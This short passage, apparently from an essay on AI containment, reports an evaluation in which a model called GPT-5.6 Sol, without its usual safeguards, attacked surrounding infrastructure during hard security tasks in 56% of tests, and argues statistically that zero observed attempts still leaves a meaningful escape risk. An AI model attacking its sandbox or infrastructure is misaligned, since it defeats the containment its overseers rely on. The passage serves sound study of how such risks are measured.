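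Some developers also argue that a well-trained agent will not try to escape. OpenAI tested this by giving models very hard security tasks and checking whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. An agent that never searches for flaws won't find any, so a 5% assurance would stay valid indefinitely if the chance of the agent ever searching were below 5%.

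But even if 100 tests produced no attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if ten agents decided independently, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would search for flaws.
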